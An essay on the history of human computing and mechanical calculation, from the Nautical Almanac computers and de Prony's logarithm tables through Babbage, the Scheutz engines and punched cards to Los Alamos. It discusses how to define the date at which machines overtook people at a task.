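# ENIAC and the mechanisation of arithmetic: when machines overtook human computers, and what that date shows about AI

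## Human computers and how their work was organised

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. Observatories, almanac offices, insurance companies and armies hired them to work through long calculations by fixed rules. They worked at first with pen, paper and books of tables, and later with desk calculators, hand-cranked or electric machines that did one arithmetic operation at a time while a person entered the numbers and wrote down the results. Electronic machines took over both the work and the name in the years after 1945. The best known of the early ones is ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania built to calculate the paths of shells for the US Army.

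Writers on ENIAC often repeat that a person needed about 20 hours to calculate one such path and the machine about 30 seconds, a ratio of 2,400 to one. People who argue about AI use this comparison as a precedent for machines overtaking people at a mental task. Whether it dates that moment depends on what tools the person had, whether anyone checked the answer, and how much work came before the first addition, none of which the two figures include. Employers of human computers had been dealing with these matters since the 1760s.

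### The almanac and the observatory

The *Nautical Almanac* was a yearly book of predicted positions of the moon, sun and stars, which the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, published from 1767. A navigator measured the angle between the moon and the sun or a star, used the tables to find the Greenwich time at which that angle occurred, and worked out the ship's longitude from the difference between Greenwich time and local time. According to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards, an 18th-century woman who worked for decades*, the arithmetic took upwards of four hours with an older handbook and about 30 minutes with the almanac. The almanac saved this time because Maskelyne's computers had already done most of the calculation ashore, in some cases years ahead.

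Greenwich did not have the staff for this, so Maskelyne sent the work out to people to do at home. He gave them "precepts", meaning step-by-step rules, and printed forms that broke each calculation into lines and indicated which of fourteen books of tables to consult for each value (Daston 2017, *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*). The computer looked up a number, copied it into its place, added or subtracted, and went on to the next line. Each computer calculated a whole month of the moon's positions or of the tides at a time. A second person, the "anti-computer", did the same month separately, and a third, the "comparer", compared the two results.

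Two people's answers check each other only if they work separately, and Maskelyne took care to ensure that they did. In his *Diary of 'Nautical Almanac' work*, a notebook he began in November 1791, he drew up tables of who had computed and who had compared each month, so that no two people formed a pair twice in a year. Some lived hundreds of miles apart and had little chance to copy. He also recorded their errors and punctuality, and lent them the books, which few could afford. When a computer named Philip Turner died in 1800, his landlord returned all the borrowed tables and books except Taylor's logarithms, which Maskelyne suspected somebody had pawned or otherwise got rid of.

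Duplicate calculation caught slips of arithmetic, but it could not catch a misprint in tables that both computers used, however far apart they were. Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating engines, wrote in an 1822 letter about his first engine to the chemist Humphry Davy that independent computers who use the same tables will agree in the same errors. A friend of his had corrected more than five hundred mistakes in one French set of tables of the sun and moon.

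The network still did the work faster than the almanac needed. From 1773 the almanac paid Mary Edwards's husband for computing, but she did nearly all of it. She took the job in her own name when he died in 1784, and was soon doing half of each year's computing. By 1793 she and her colleagues were ten years ahead of the calendar, and the Board of Longitude, which paid for the almanac, stopped the work for more than four years.

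In 1831 the government moved the almanac's computing into a London office. William Dunkin, a former Cornish miner who had computed for Maskelyne at home in Truro, was the only member of the old network who moved with it, and he regretted it for the rest of his life. His son Edwin started at the Royal Observatory in August 1838, aged seventeen, under a later Astronomer Royal, George Airy. Daston quotes Edwin's description of his first day. At eight in the morning he was on a high chair in the Octagon Room, with a huge book of printed forms for calculating the position of Mercury. After hardly any instruction, he made his first entries "with a slow and tremulous hand", and he worked until eight in the evening with an hour off for dinner.

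Airy cut the computers' day from eleven hours to eight that same year. Attention, more than goodwill, limited how long people could compute, and a human computer could not keep up a ten-minute pace all day. In 1837 computers had protested against an extra hour of work on Halley's Comet because nine to five was already more than enough of such tedious work. As late as 1930, the outgoing head of the almanac office told his successor that five hours of really hard work was all anyone could do.

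Each of Maskelyne's home computers calculated a month of tables from beginning to end. The boys in Airy's office also took turns observing at night, and one of them, Edwin Dunkin, became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Neither system divided the work as a factory would. The standard example of calculation split into pieces so small that workers need not know what they were for comes from France.

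### De Prony's logarithms

Gaspard de Prony, an engineer, became director of the Bureau du cadastre, the French land-registry office, in 1791. The revolutionary government was introducing the metric system and wanted to divide the right angle decimally too, which made every existing table of sines and tangents awkward to use. De Prony took on the job of replacing these tables and of tabulating the logarithms of all the whole numbers up to 200,000, to at least fourteen decimals. Daston dates the project from 1791, and Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, dates the start of the calculations to 1793.

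De Prony said that he decided to manufacture logarithms the way a factory makes pins after opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the pin factory. In Smith's example, ten workers who each do a few steps make thousands of times more pins than ten who each do every step. De Prony divided his workers into three tiers. In the first, a handful of leading mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. In the second, seven or eight calculators who knew algebra and calculus turned the formulas into starting numbers and instructions. The third tier, by his account 70 or 80 people, did the rest. *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* (De Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016) quotes him as saying that people in this tier needed to know only addition and subtraction.

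The method of differences made the scheme possible by reducing most of the work of tabulating logarithms to addition and subtraction. For a function *f* tabulated at equal steps, the first difference at *x* is Δ*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + 1) − *f*(*x*), the second difference is the difference between neighbouring first differences, and so on. For a polynomial of degree *n*, the *n*th difference is constant. The higher differences of a smooth function such as the logarithm are not exactly constant, but they change so little over a short stretch that one of them can be treated as fixed. A skilled person then works out a single line of the table, and the lines below it follow by addition.

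| Number | Logarithm, by addition | First difference | Second difference | Third difference (fixed) | True logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00000000 | 0.00432137 | −0.00004258 | 0.00000083 | 2.00000000 |
| 101 | 2.00432137 | 0.00427879 | −0.00004175 | 0.00000083 | 2.00432137 |
| 102 | 2.00860016 | 0.00423704 | −0.00004092 | 0.00000083 | 2.00860017 |
| 103 | 2.01283720 | 0.00419612 | −0.00004009 | 0.00000083 | 2.01283722 |
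| 104 | 2.01703332 | 0.00415603 | −0.00003926 | 0.00000083 | 2.01703334 |
| 105 | 2.02118935 | | | | 2.02118930 |

A mathematician has to work out only the line for 100. To get the logarithm of 101, the worker takes the logarithm of 100 and adds the first difference next to it. The new first difference is the old one plus the old second difference, and the new second difference is the old one plus 0.00000083. Each line takes three additions, with subtraction replacing addition when a difference is negative, and the worker doesn't need to know what a logarithm is.

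The last column shows the catch. The eighth decimal is wrong by one at 102 and by five at 105, because the third difference is not quite constant and because each starting number carries a small rounding error. The errors grow fast. De Prony's second tier supplied a fresh starting line, which Roegel calls a pivot, at every 200th number. If *E*₀, *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ are the errors in the starting value and its first three differences, the error 200 lines further down is

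*E*₀ + 200 *E*₁ + 19,900 *E*₂ + 1,313,400 *E*₃ + …

so a slip of one unit in a third difference swells to more than 1.3 million units by the end of the stretch. The second tier therefore had to carry the higher differences to more decimals than the answer itself, and for the logarithms of numbers above 10,000 they went to five orders of differences. The pivots also provided a check, since each run of additions ought to arrive at the next pivot. Daston argues that this middle tier deserves more attention than it usually gets: its members, and not the people at the base, cut a hard problem into steps that somebody without mathematics could carry out.

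Workers at the base are usually said to have done about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day each. Louis Saget, one of de Prony's calculators, wrote in 1795 to ask for a raise, saying that he produced 200 logarithms a day and was among the best. At five additions per logarithm, that is the same 1,000 operations, or one complete stretch from pivot to pivot. Over a ten-hour day, it would be an addition every 36 seconds, on numbers of up to fourteen digits or so. The average was lower. The astronomer Joseph-Jérôme de Lalande reported in 1795 that fifteen computers produced a total of 600 results a day, or 40 each.

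The estimates of 15 computers and of 70 or 80 differ widely. De Prony himself wrote "sixty or eighty" in 1801 and between 150 and 200 in 1832. Roegel concluded from the office's salary lists that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 at one time. He also checked whether so few people could have done the work. Calculating 400,000 values twice, at 100 correct values per person per day, would take 8,000 days of work, which 16 people could do in 500 days. The lists are better evidence than the recollections of a man who was proud of the enterprise, and the calculation supports them. Roegel also thinks there may have been two or three hairdressers among the computers, whereas the story is that the base consisted of hairdressers whom the Revolution had put out of work.

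Accounts differ more sharply about the checking. De Prony maintained that he had planned from the outset to have everything calculated twice, and Lalande, writing while the work was under way, also said that the computers did this. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, uses the administrative archives to reconstruct a different sequence. Eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators finished one copy in about nine months, by March 1795. De Prony's staff then produced a smaller table with seven decimals, which he later said they had calculated twice and without error in nine days. Peaucelle finds that it took about five weeks and that the manuscript is full of corrections, many of them in the third or fourth decimal. Meanwhile, Jean-François Callet had published a rival table that quickly gained a reputation for accuracy. According to Peaucelle, de Prony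 had the great tables calculated a second time only after this, beginning in November 1795, with 45 of his 75 employees. Comparing and correcting the two copies lasted until February 1798. The most common error was a single wrong digit, usually caused by a mistake in carrying a one.

Lalande's report counts against Peaucelle's account, unless Lalande was repeating what de Prony had told him. Roegel also dates the completion of the tables to about the middle of 1796. But if Peaucelle's dates are even roughly right, calculating the tables took nine months, and correcting them took another two and a half years with twice as many people. The government never published the tables. De Prony blamed the collapse of the currency in which it was paying the printer, but Peaucelle thinks the errors were at least as much to blame.

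In his most famous remark, made in 1824, de Prony recalled that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of "the most limited intelligence", people who led "an automatic existence, so to speak". Babbage repeatedly cited the remark when he argued that an engine could replace the bottom tier of workers. It is weak evidence, because de Prony wrote it down nearly thirty years after the event and it made his own scheme look good. It also fits badly with Peaucelle's staff records, in which sixteen of the people who worked on the second copy were geographers who had won their posts in a national competition. Still, de Prony's contemporaries concluded from it that adding long columns correctly took patience but not much intelligence.

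### What a crossover date has to state

A crossover date is when a machine first outperforms people at a task. Human computing took such different forms that a crossover date for it means little unless four things are specified.

- The task, which is the piece of work that both sides have to do. Adding two fourteen-digit numbers is one task, and producing a month of checked lunar positions is another.
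- The kind of machine. A desk calculator that multiplies once each time a person works it differs from a machine that runs through a whole calculation unattended.
- The human baseline, meaning the person or group on the other side and the tools they may use: Edwin Dunkin alone with a pen, say, or two computers and a comparer with fourteen books of tables.
- The measure by which one side beats the other, which may be operation speed, end-to-end time, accuracy or cost.

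Operation speed is how fast a single addition or multiplication is done, as in de Prony's figure of 1,000 a day. End-to-end time runs from receiving a problem to having a checked answer, including preparation, faults and checking. For the French tables, on Peaucelle's dates, it was a little over four years. It also includes setup time, which is how long someone needs to prepare a machine for a new kind of problem. Human computers also needed setup time, but not much. Dunkin was filling in forms for Mercury within minutes of sitting down. Accuracy is the share of results that are right. Peaucelle gives an example from printing, where the one surviving printed page of the great table of sines has 13 wrong digits out of some 7,700. Cost is the money spent on the finished work, such as the £70 that a computer earned for the almanac of 1767.

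## Calculating machines from Pascal to the office adding machine

Inventors were building adding machines more than a century before Maskelyne hired his first computer. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal began work on his in 1642. According to James Tam, who teaches the history of computing at the University of Calgary, Pascal went through nearly 50 prototypes before he showed the machine in public in 1645. He then tried to sell it, without much success. Pascal and later inventors could all build wheels that added single digits, but most of their trouble came from carrying to the next digit.

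### Carrying a ten

A geared adder holds a number on a row of wheels, one for each digit, with ten positions on each wheel marked 0 to 9. If a wheel stands at 7 and the user adds 5, the wheel turns five positions, passes 9 and stops at 2. The wheel to its left then has to move forward one position, because 7 + 5 is 12. In the simplest design, a single tooth on the first wheel pushes the next wheel forward as the first one passes from 9 to 0.

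This works badly for a sum like 999 + 1. The units wheel has to push the tens wheel, which pushes the hundreds wheel, which pushes the thousands wheel, so the hand on the units wheel has to supply the force to move all four at once. Wilhelm Schickard, a German professor, had designed an adder with this type of carry in the 1620s. Tam notes that a carry across more than a few digits could damage its gears.

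Pascal's solution was to store the force for a carry in advance, using a small weighted arm, the *sautoir*, between each wheel and the next. History-Computer's *Pascaline Calculator History* explains that a wheel lifts the arm as it turns and drops it on passing from 9 to 0. The falling arm then pushes the next wheel forward by one. In a long carry, the arms fall one after another, and the user needs no extra force because earlier additions have already lifted them bit by bit.

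Museums disagree about how well Pascal's carry mechanism worked. The Computer History Museum's *Pascal Adder (Pascaline)* calls it "complicated and unreliable", and the Whipple Museum's *Mechanical Calculation* states that long carries needed much more force than a hand could provide. The Arithmeum's *Blaise Pascal's calculating machine* maintains that the machine carries perfectly across all its digits. The Whipple's objection fits Schickard's gears better than Pascal's weights, which were meant to avoid that problem. But a mechanism that is sound in principle can still fail in daily use. Daston concludes that calculating machines before the nineteenth-century Arithmometer were hard to build, expensive, unreliable and better suited to a prince's cabinet of curiosities than to an office.

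Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, wanted a machine that could multiply as well. On Pascal's machine, multiplying by 7 meant entering the same number seven times. Leibniz used a stepped drum, a cylinder with nine teeth of different lengths. The user set each digit once by sliding a small gear along the drum to where it would meet the right number of teeth. Each turn of a crank then added the whole number. Only one of Leibniz's machines survives, from about 1694, and Bruderer's *Leibniz's calculating machine* notes that the carry proved difficult here too. The historian Matthew Jones found the same difficulty in every machine he studied from Pascal to Babbage. The New York Journal of Books' review of his book *Reckoning with Matter* quotes him as writing that the inventors "underestimated the challenge of mechanizing carry".

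A clerk with a pen may have been faster than Pascal's machine. The user had to enter each digit with a stylus, which can't have taken much less time than writing it down, and carrying across three nines could break the mechanism. The machine's poor sales do not prove that it was slower, because the price would have put off many buyers anyway.

### Babbage's inference

In 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that two human computers had calculated separately. The results kept disagreeing, and Babbage exclaimed that he wished to God steam had done the calculations. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, treats this remark as the start of automatic computation. By mid-1822 Babbage had a small working model of a difference engine, which calculates tables by the method of differences, and was campaigning for a full-size one.

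Babbage based part of his case on de Prony's workers. De Prony maintained that the least intelligent of them made the fewest mistakes, and Babbage reasoned that if so, the work needed no understanding and a machine could do it. In his letter to Davy, he proposed replacing the bottom tier of workers with machinery and keeping only enough people to copy down its figures. Ten years later, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, he wrote that these workers' calculations "may almost be termed mechanical".

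A person who can add without understanding logarithms still has to think while adding, and Daston points out that human computers had to pay close attention all day to avoid mistakes. But Babbage's conclusion did not depend on the workers being mindless. He needed only fixed rules that determined every result, so that gears could follow them, and the method of differences provided those.

A difference engine has one column of wheels for the value in the table and another for each order of differences. Each wheel holds one digit. A person works out the first line of the table and sets the wheels by hand. The engine then repeatedly adds each difference into the neighbouring column and passes the results to a mechanism that stamps them into a mould for a printing plate.

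Each of de Prony's workers had to do the additions on a line one at a time, while the first completed difference engines did half of them at once. In the first half of each cycle, the engines added the even differences to the odd ones, and in the second half they added the odd differences to the even ones and to the value. The fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on) are a convenient example because their fourth difference is always 24.

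| Stage | Value | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Fourth difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting line | 1 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 24 |
| First half-cycle | 1 | 15 | 14 | 36 | 24 |
| Second half-cycle | 16 | 15 | 50 | 36 | 24 |
| Third half-cycle | 16 | 65 | 50 | 60 | 24 |
| Fourth half-cycle | 81 | 65 | 110 | 60 | 24 |

In the first half-cycle, the engine adds 24 to 12 and, at the same time, 14 to 1. In the second, it adds 36 to 14 and 15 to 1, the latter giving 16. Extra orders of differences therefore take no extra time, whereas a human worker had to do another addition on every line for each one.

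Babbage never finished his engine. His engineer, Joseph Clement, assembled part of it in 1832, then stopped work and dismissed his men in 1833 after a dispute over compensation. The British government had spent £17,000 by 1842, when it refused to spend any more. Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, disagrees with the writers who have often called this decision short-sighted. Wilkes ran the computer laboratory at Cambridge and had sat on a committee that produced mathematical tables in the 1930s. He points out that the engine could only fill in a table between values that somebody had already calculated. In de Prony's office, the engine would have left the two upper tiers with as much work as before.

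The public argument for the engine was accuracy. Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer, wrote in 1834 that publishers had acknowledged more than 3,700 errors in a sample of 40 volumes of tables. Swade thinks Lardner emphasised errors because the institutes hosting his lectures considered the mathematics too hard for their audiences. He also objects that Lardner took no account of how users had gradually corrected the older tables.

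Wilkes adds that a person could find such errors without repeating the calculation. If one value in a table is wrong by 1 in the last place, five neighbouring fourth differences are off by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1. This pattern is easy to see in a column of numbers that should change smoothly. Babbage and his contemporaries seem to have known little about this check. Airy, who employed the boy computers at Greenwich, was one of several experts who rejected the engine as a way of making tables.

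Babbage had meanwhile moved on to the Analytical Engine, a design for a machine that could have evaluated any formula. Wilkes admires it far more than the difference engine, but Babbage never built it or settled how a user would set up a problem on it.

### The Scheutz engines at work

Georg Scheutz, a printer and newspaper editor in Stockholm, read Lardner's article and decided to build his own difference engine. He and his son Edvard finished a full-size one in October 1853 (Archibald, 1947, *P. G. Scheutz, Publicist, Author, Scientific Mechanician, and Edvard Scheutz, Engineer*). It handled numbers of up to fifteen digits and four orders of differences.

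The makers published sample tables in 1857, and some copies contain a printed slip stating that their next machine might calculate and mould twenty pages while a compositor set the type for one. This would be ten times the existing rate, which implies that their current engine could produce two pages in that time. The comparison is with a typesetter copying a finished table, not with a human computer, and it leaves out the time somebody spent calculating the starting lines.

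The machine periodically needed a new starting line. William Gravatt, the engineer who ran it in London, worked out how far it could go before the digits beyond the fifteenth began to matter. It could print 148 values in each direction from a starting line for a table to eight decimals, and about 800 for a table to five. After that, someone had to calculate new numbers and set the wheels again, much as de Prony's second tier had done at every 200th number.

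The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, acquired this first engine for $5,000. The staff used it in 1858 on tables of Mars for the American nautical almanac, and in 1975 Wilkes saw a bound table of refraction at the observatory that the engine had calculated. Archibald was therefore wrong to write that it stood there unused until 1924. Joseph Winlock, who ran the almanac, told the Navy in 1858 that he admired the machine, but the trial had not convinced him that it could compute any considerable part of the almanac more cheaply than people using the ordinary methods.

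The British government ordered a second engine for £1,200 on the advice of William Farr, the chief statistician of the General Register Office. The London firm of Bryan Donkin delivered it in July 1859 and lost £615 on the contract. Farr wanted the engine for the *English Life Table* of 1864. The table drew on records of 6.5 million deaths, sorted by age, and insurance companies used it to set their premiums.

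The engine did not save much on this job. According to History of Information's *William Farr Publishes the First Instances of a Printing Calculator*, the machine set only 28 of the book's 600 pages of tables completely and another 216 in part. Archibald lists 29 complete pages and 213 that he marks as "mostly" the machine's. The government's printers estimated that setting the entire book with the engine would have saved only 10 per cent of the cost of ordinary typesetting.

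That estimate covers only the typesetting. On the calculation, Farr wrote that the machine needed "incessant attention". His staff had to enter the differences, check the results and correct the mechanism when it slipped, because the Scheutzes had left out the devices Babbage had intended to guard against mechanical error. Wilkes holds that the engines worked as designed, and that they fell out of use either because they could do so little or because they were more trouble than they were worth. Farr's description supports the second explanation. His office soon went back to human computers with logarithm tables, and kept them until 1911.

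Difference engines were by then much faster than people at individual operations. George Grant, an American engineer, exhibited one in Philadelphia in 1876 that reportedly produced 10 to 12 values a minute when cranked by hand. At that rate it would have needed 20 minutes or less for the 200 logarithms that Saget claimed as a day's work in de Prony's office. But addition was only part of making a table, and the engines did not make the rest any cheaper. Martin Wiberg in Sweden and Christel Hamann in Germany also built difference engines, but each remained a single model, as De Mol and Durand-Richard note. The Scheutzes both died bankrupt, according to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*. A French textbook of 1928 still credited the London Scheutz engine with calculating and printing 605 tables, apparently because the life tables end on page 605.

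### The Arithmometer and the adding machine

The Arithmometer, a much less ambitious machine, did sell. Charles Xavier Thomas de Colmar, a French businessman, invented it in 1820. It used Leibniz's stepped drum and could add, subtract, multiply and divide. To multiply a number by 243, the operator set the number on sliders, turned the crank three times, shifted the carriage one place, turned the crank four times, shifted the carriage again and turned the crank twice. After these nine turns and two shifts, the operator read off the answer and wrote it down.

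The Arithmometer spread slowly. Daston gives sales of about 500 between 1821 and 1865, or roughly eleven a year, and about 18,000 in use around the world by 1910. The main buyers were insurance companies, which complained that it often broke down and took considerable dexterity to operate. At the Paris exhibition of 1855, the judges preferred the Scheutz difference engine and gave it a gold medal. But the Arithmometer was more useful in an office because it could do whatever arithmetic came up, while a difference engine could only tabulate.

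Adding machines with keys followed in the last decades of the century. On key-driven machines such as the Comptometer, which the American Dorr Felt was selling by 1890, pressing a key added the digit at once. On machines like those Burroughs made, the keys only set up the number, and a crank or motor then added it and printed it on paper. Key-driven machines took inventors a long time to develop, again because of the carry. *Calculation*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, explains that a carry into one column can set off a carry into the next. A fast operator also presses keys in several columns at once, so a carry may reach a wheel that is already turning.

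By the 1910s calculating machines were standard equipment in insurance offices, census bureaus and railway administrations in several countries. By the 1920s better machining had made them accurate enough for users to stop checking the results by hand. Firms presumably bought so many because a clerk with a machine could add long columns faster than a clerk without one, or at least more cheaply. But sales figures don't measure the size of that advantage or the skill of the clerks.

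In the 1890s Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who later devised an early intelligence test, studied two calculating prodigies, Jacques Inaudi and Pericles Diamandi, in his laboratory at the Sorbonne. He tested one of them against four cashiers from the Bon Marché, a Paris department store, who added up prices in their heads all day. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplication by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits.

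No machine took part. A shop cashier with years of practice was the fastest at small multiplications, and a stage performer was the fastest at large ones, so a machine might have beaten every human at one kind of problem years before it did so at the other. Binet concluded that the prodigies were remarkable mainly for their memory and power of attention. Their advantage in memory matters much less once the cashier can write the digits down or use a machine that holds them on its wheels.

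### Tools and replacements

An Arithmometer is a tool, because a person has to set the numbers and turn the crank for every step. The fair comparison is therefore between a person who has the machine and a person who doesn't. A replacement for a human computer would carry out a whole stretch of the work without anyone intervening. The Scheutz engine came close to this for a few hundred lines of a table at a time, when it didn't slip.

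The operator's speed limits how fast work with a tool can go. Suppose a clerk takes 20 seconds to enter two numbers and write down the answer, and the machine takes 5 seconds to multiply them. A machine that multiplied instantly would shorten the job by only a fifth. In 1931 the psychologists J.-M. Lahy and S. Korngold studied women who operated calculating machines for the French railways. They counted sixteen separate steps in each calculation, from inserting the paper to clearing the numbers, and found that no operator could keep up the necessary attention for long without a rest.

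Under Leslie Comrie, who became its head in 1930, Britain's almanac office replaced well-paid computers who used logarithms, many of them at home, with young women who used calculating machines in the office. Daston reports that the new methods were at least 20 per cent cheaper. The women also earned less than the people they replaced, so the machines did not account for all of the saving. Two of the women each needed three months of private lessons in computing from Comrie. Preparing the work for the machines and their operators took up 20 or 30 per cent of the calculation, and for a time the office was still a year behind schedule.

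Comrie also found an ordinary office machine that could do what Babbage had wanted. The National accounting machine, made for bookkeeping, had six registers and could add the contents of one to another. Wilkes describes how an operator entered a value from a table and pressed the operating key seven times, and the machine printed the value and its differences up to the fifth. It could also build a table from its differences, with only three new numbers to enter at the start of each stretch. The operator still had to press the key for every step, but no longer had to copy figures from one column to another, which had caused many of the mistakes.

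Scientists were slower than offices to adopt machines. Much of their work used sines, logarithms and other functions that no desk machine could produce, so they needed books of tables even if they had a machine. Logarithm tables also let them multiply on paper by adding. In 1933 the French mathematician Louis Couffignal published *Les Machines à calculer*, a survey of the machines then available. He defined a true calculating machine as one that removed everything that could demand real mental effort, but he conceded that nobody could compare the machines without considering what the operator had to do. He wrote that "mental calculation aided by writing and numerical tables" was still the usual method for scientific purposes.

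## Punched cards, relays and the Los Alamos contest, 1928 to 1945

In May 1928 Britain's almanac office asked the Admiralty for money to lease a Hollerith machine. Leslie Comrie, not yet head of the office, wanted to use it to calculate the positions of the Moon. Hollerith machines were punched-card office machines that sorted and added numbers stored as holes in cards, and people carried the cards between them. Herman Hollerith developed the first ones for the 1890 US census, and the company that grew out of his business took the name International Business Machines (IBM) in 1924.

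The plan was estimated to cost £607, while the method it was meant to replace cost £500 a year. Daston, who found the estimate in the office's letters, lists £264 for rent, £100 for cards, £234 in wages for the women who would punch the cards and run the machine, and £9 for electricity. The office's human computers were adding up figures from seven different tables, 10,000 times over. Before the machine could do any of this adding, the staff would have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards.

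These numbers don't all fit together. Forty figures to a card is reasonable, since a Hollerith card of the time had 45 columns. But Daston also reports that the £100 was for 10,000 cards, and at that price 300,000 would have cost £3,000. Either the £100 covered all 300,000 cards or the true cost was far above £607.

The office conceded that there would be "a heavy initial cost" but expected greater speed, greater accuracy and less mental fatigue to make up for it. The Admiralty approved the lease that December.

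The machine could add faster than a person and still cost more, because the estimate included the work done before the adding. Much of that work had to be done only once. A human computer who had added up the figures for one year had to start again for the next, but punched cards could be reused whenever later years drew on the same tables. Suppose the cards and wages were a single expense and only the rent and electricity recurred. The second year would then cost £273, and the two years together £880, against £1,000 by the old method. This assumption favours the machine, since somebody had to run it in the second year too, but it shows how a method that costs more in the first year can cost less over two without getting any faster.

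The office's eventual saving of at least 20 per cent came from all its new methods together, so it doesn't show that the Hollerith machine paid for itself. The machines also needed far more preparation than the old system. Under the old system, the head of the office told one man, W. F. Doaken, to "do the Moon Transit", and received copy for the printer four or five months later. Under the new one, six or seven people shared the job, and a supervisor had to give them 100 to 120 different sets of instructions. Georges Bolle, who ran the accounts of a French railway, drew the rule "First organize, then mechanize" from his experience of introducing the same machines there.

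### Wallace Eckert's astronomy

Wallace Eckert, an astronomer at Columbia University, took up Comrie's idea in 1933. (He was not related to Presper Eckert, who co-designed ENIAC.) According to Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, Wallace Eckert persuaded IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, to donate a type 601 multiplying punch, which IBM modified for interpolating in tables. Comrie's machines could only add, but the 601 read two numbers from a card, multiplied them and punched the answer on the same card. Its operator could give it a different job by changing a plugboard, a removable panel whose wires connected the card's columns to the parts of the machine. Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues (1978), in *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s*, note that changing the previous model's job meant rewiring the machine itself.

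Punched cards also changed the order of the work. A human computer normally took one case through every step before starting the next. Punched-card operators ran a whole deck of cases through one step, then changed the plugboard or carried the deck to another machine for the next step. This method suited problems that repeated the same steps hundreds of times, but for a one-off calculation, most of the work was preparation.

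Eckert used the machines to calculate the orbits of planets and the motion of the Moon. In 1937 his laboratory opened to other astronomers, and in 1940 he published a handbook, *Punched Card Methods in Scientific Computing*. He then moved to the US Naval Observatory to produce navigation tables for ships and aircraft. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, set up a similar installation in 1941 to calculate artillery tables. Archer counts 12 to 15 more at other agencies and defence contractors during the war.

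### Automatic machines before ENIAC

All of these installations stopped after each operation until someone moved the cards. By 1940 several inventors were building machines that went from one operation to the next automatically. Most used relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. A few used vacuum tubes, which switch far faster because they have no moving parts.

| Machine | Builder and date | Task | Switching parts | State of completion |
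|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Number Calculator | George Stibitz at Bell Labs, in use from 1940 | Arithmetic with complex numbers, for telephone engineers | Relays | Finished and in use, but limited to this task |
| Z3 | Konrad Zuse in Berlin, 1941 | Calculations that a punched strip of film specified | Relays | Worked, but bombing later destroyed it |
| Atanasoff-Berry machine | John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry at Iowa State College, from the late 1930s | Systems of linear equations with up to thirty unknowns | Vacuum tubes | Arithmetic worked, but input and output did not |
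| Colossus | British Post Office engineers, 1944 | Breaking German codes | Vacuum tubes | Finished and in use, in secret |
| Harvard Mark I | Howard Aiken and IBM, 1944 | Long calculations that a punched paper tape specified | Relays and rotating wheels | Finished and in use |

The relay machines were slow by later standards. In *Faster, Faster*, the historian Paul Ceruzzi says ENIAC was about 500 times as fast as any electromechanical computer, and Lazarus and colleagues give its speed as about 500 operations a second. Together these figures imply that the relay machines did roughly one operation a second, though multiplication took longer than addition. They were still faster than a person with a desk calculator, who could hardly enter two ten-digit numbers in a second, let alone write down the result. According to Archer, the two relay calculators that IBM delivered to Aberdeen in December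 1944 were the fastest multipliers before ENIAC.

Ceruzzi points out that the published accounts of the Bell Labs machines and the Mark I rated them by the number of people they could replace. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had sold steam engines by the number of horses they could replace. Such a rating includes a human baseline, but it is meaningful only if the reader knows what equipment those people used and whether the count includes whoever prepared the tape. It is also valid only if twice as many people do twice as much work, which Ceruzzi doubts for large teams because at some point nobody can coordinate them.

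Which of these machines was the first computer depends on the kind of computer meant. The Z3 has the best claim to be the first working machine that followed a changeable program automatically. Atanasoff's machine was the first that was both electronic and digital, but its sequence of operations was fixed, and Ceruzzi writes that it never did any useful work. Colossus was electronic and it worked, but it processed coded messages instead of solving equations. Ceruzzi calls ENIAC the "first working electronic numeric digital computer". "Working" excludes Atanasoff's machine, "electronic" excludes the Z3 and the Mark I, and "numeric" excludes Colossus. "Digital" excludes analogue machines such as the differential analyser, which solved equations by turning wheels and shafts.

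In 1973 (Ceruzzi gives 1974), however, Judge Earl Larson declared the ENIAC patent invalid and held that John Mauchly, who designed ENIAC with Presper Eckert, had taken the idea of an electronic digital computer from Atanasoff. Mauchly had met Atanasoff in December 1940 and later travelled to Iowa to examine his machine. Ceruzzi accepts that the visit turned Mauchly's ideas into a practical proposal. But he credits Mauchly and Eckert with the first machine that worked, and adds that users could change ENIAC's sequence of operations.

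Larson's patent ruling was about who had the idea. The Atanasoff-Berry machine can't give us a crossover date because it never did the work of human computers. The relay machines might, but most of the evidence about them doesn't compare them with human computers. At Los Alamos in 1944, human computers and the older punched-card machines worked on the same problem at the same time.

### The two groups at Los Alamos

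In the spring of 1943, the physicists Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson set up a hand-computing group at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed the atomic bomb. It began with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists on the staff, and grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*). Several had degrees in mathematics. Five or six at a time worked four-hour shifts at desk calculators, mostly ten-digit electric machines made by Marchant. Mary Frankel, Stanley's wife, who had studied mathematics and psychology, wrote the instructions. The group calculated the more important problems twice and checked the results at intermediate points.

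Most jobs took a few days or less. But by the autumn of 1943 the group was struggling with the physics of the gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The combined shape was so awkward that a single calculation could take many months. Dana Mitchell, who handled the laboratory's purchasing, had come from Columbia and knew Eckert's machines. He thought the machines could cut that time to a few weeks.

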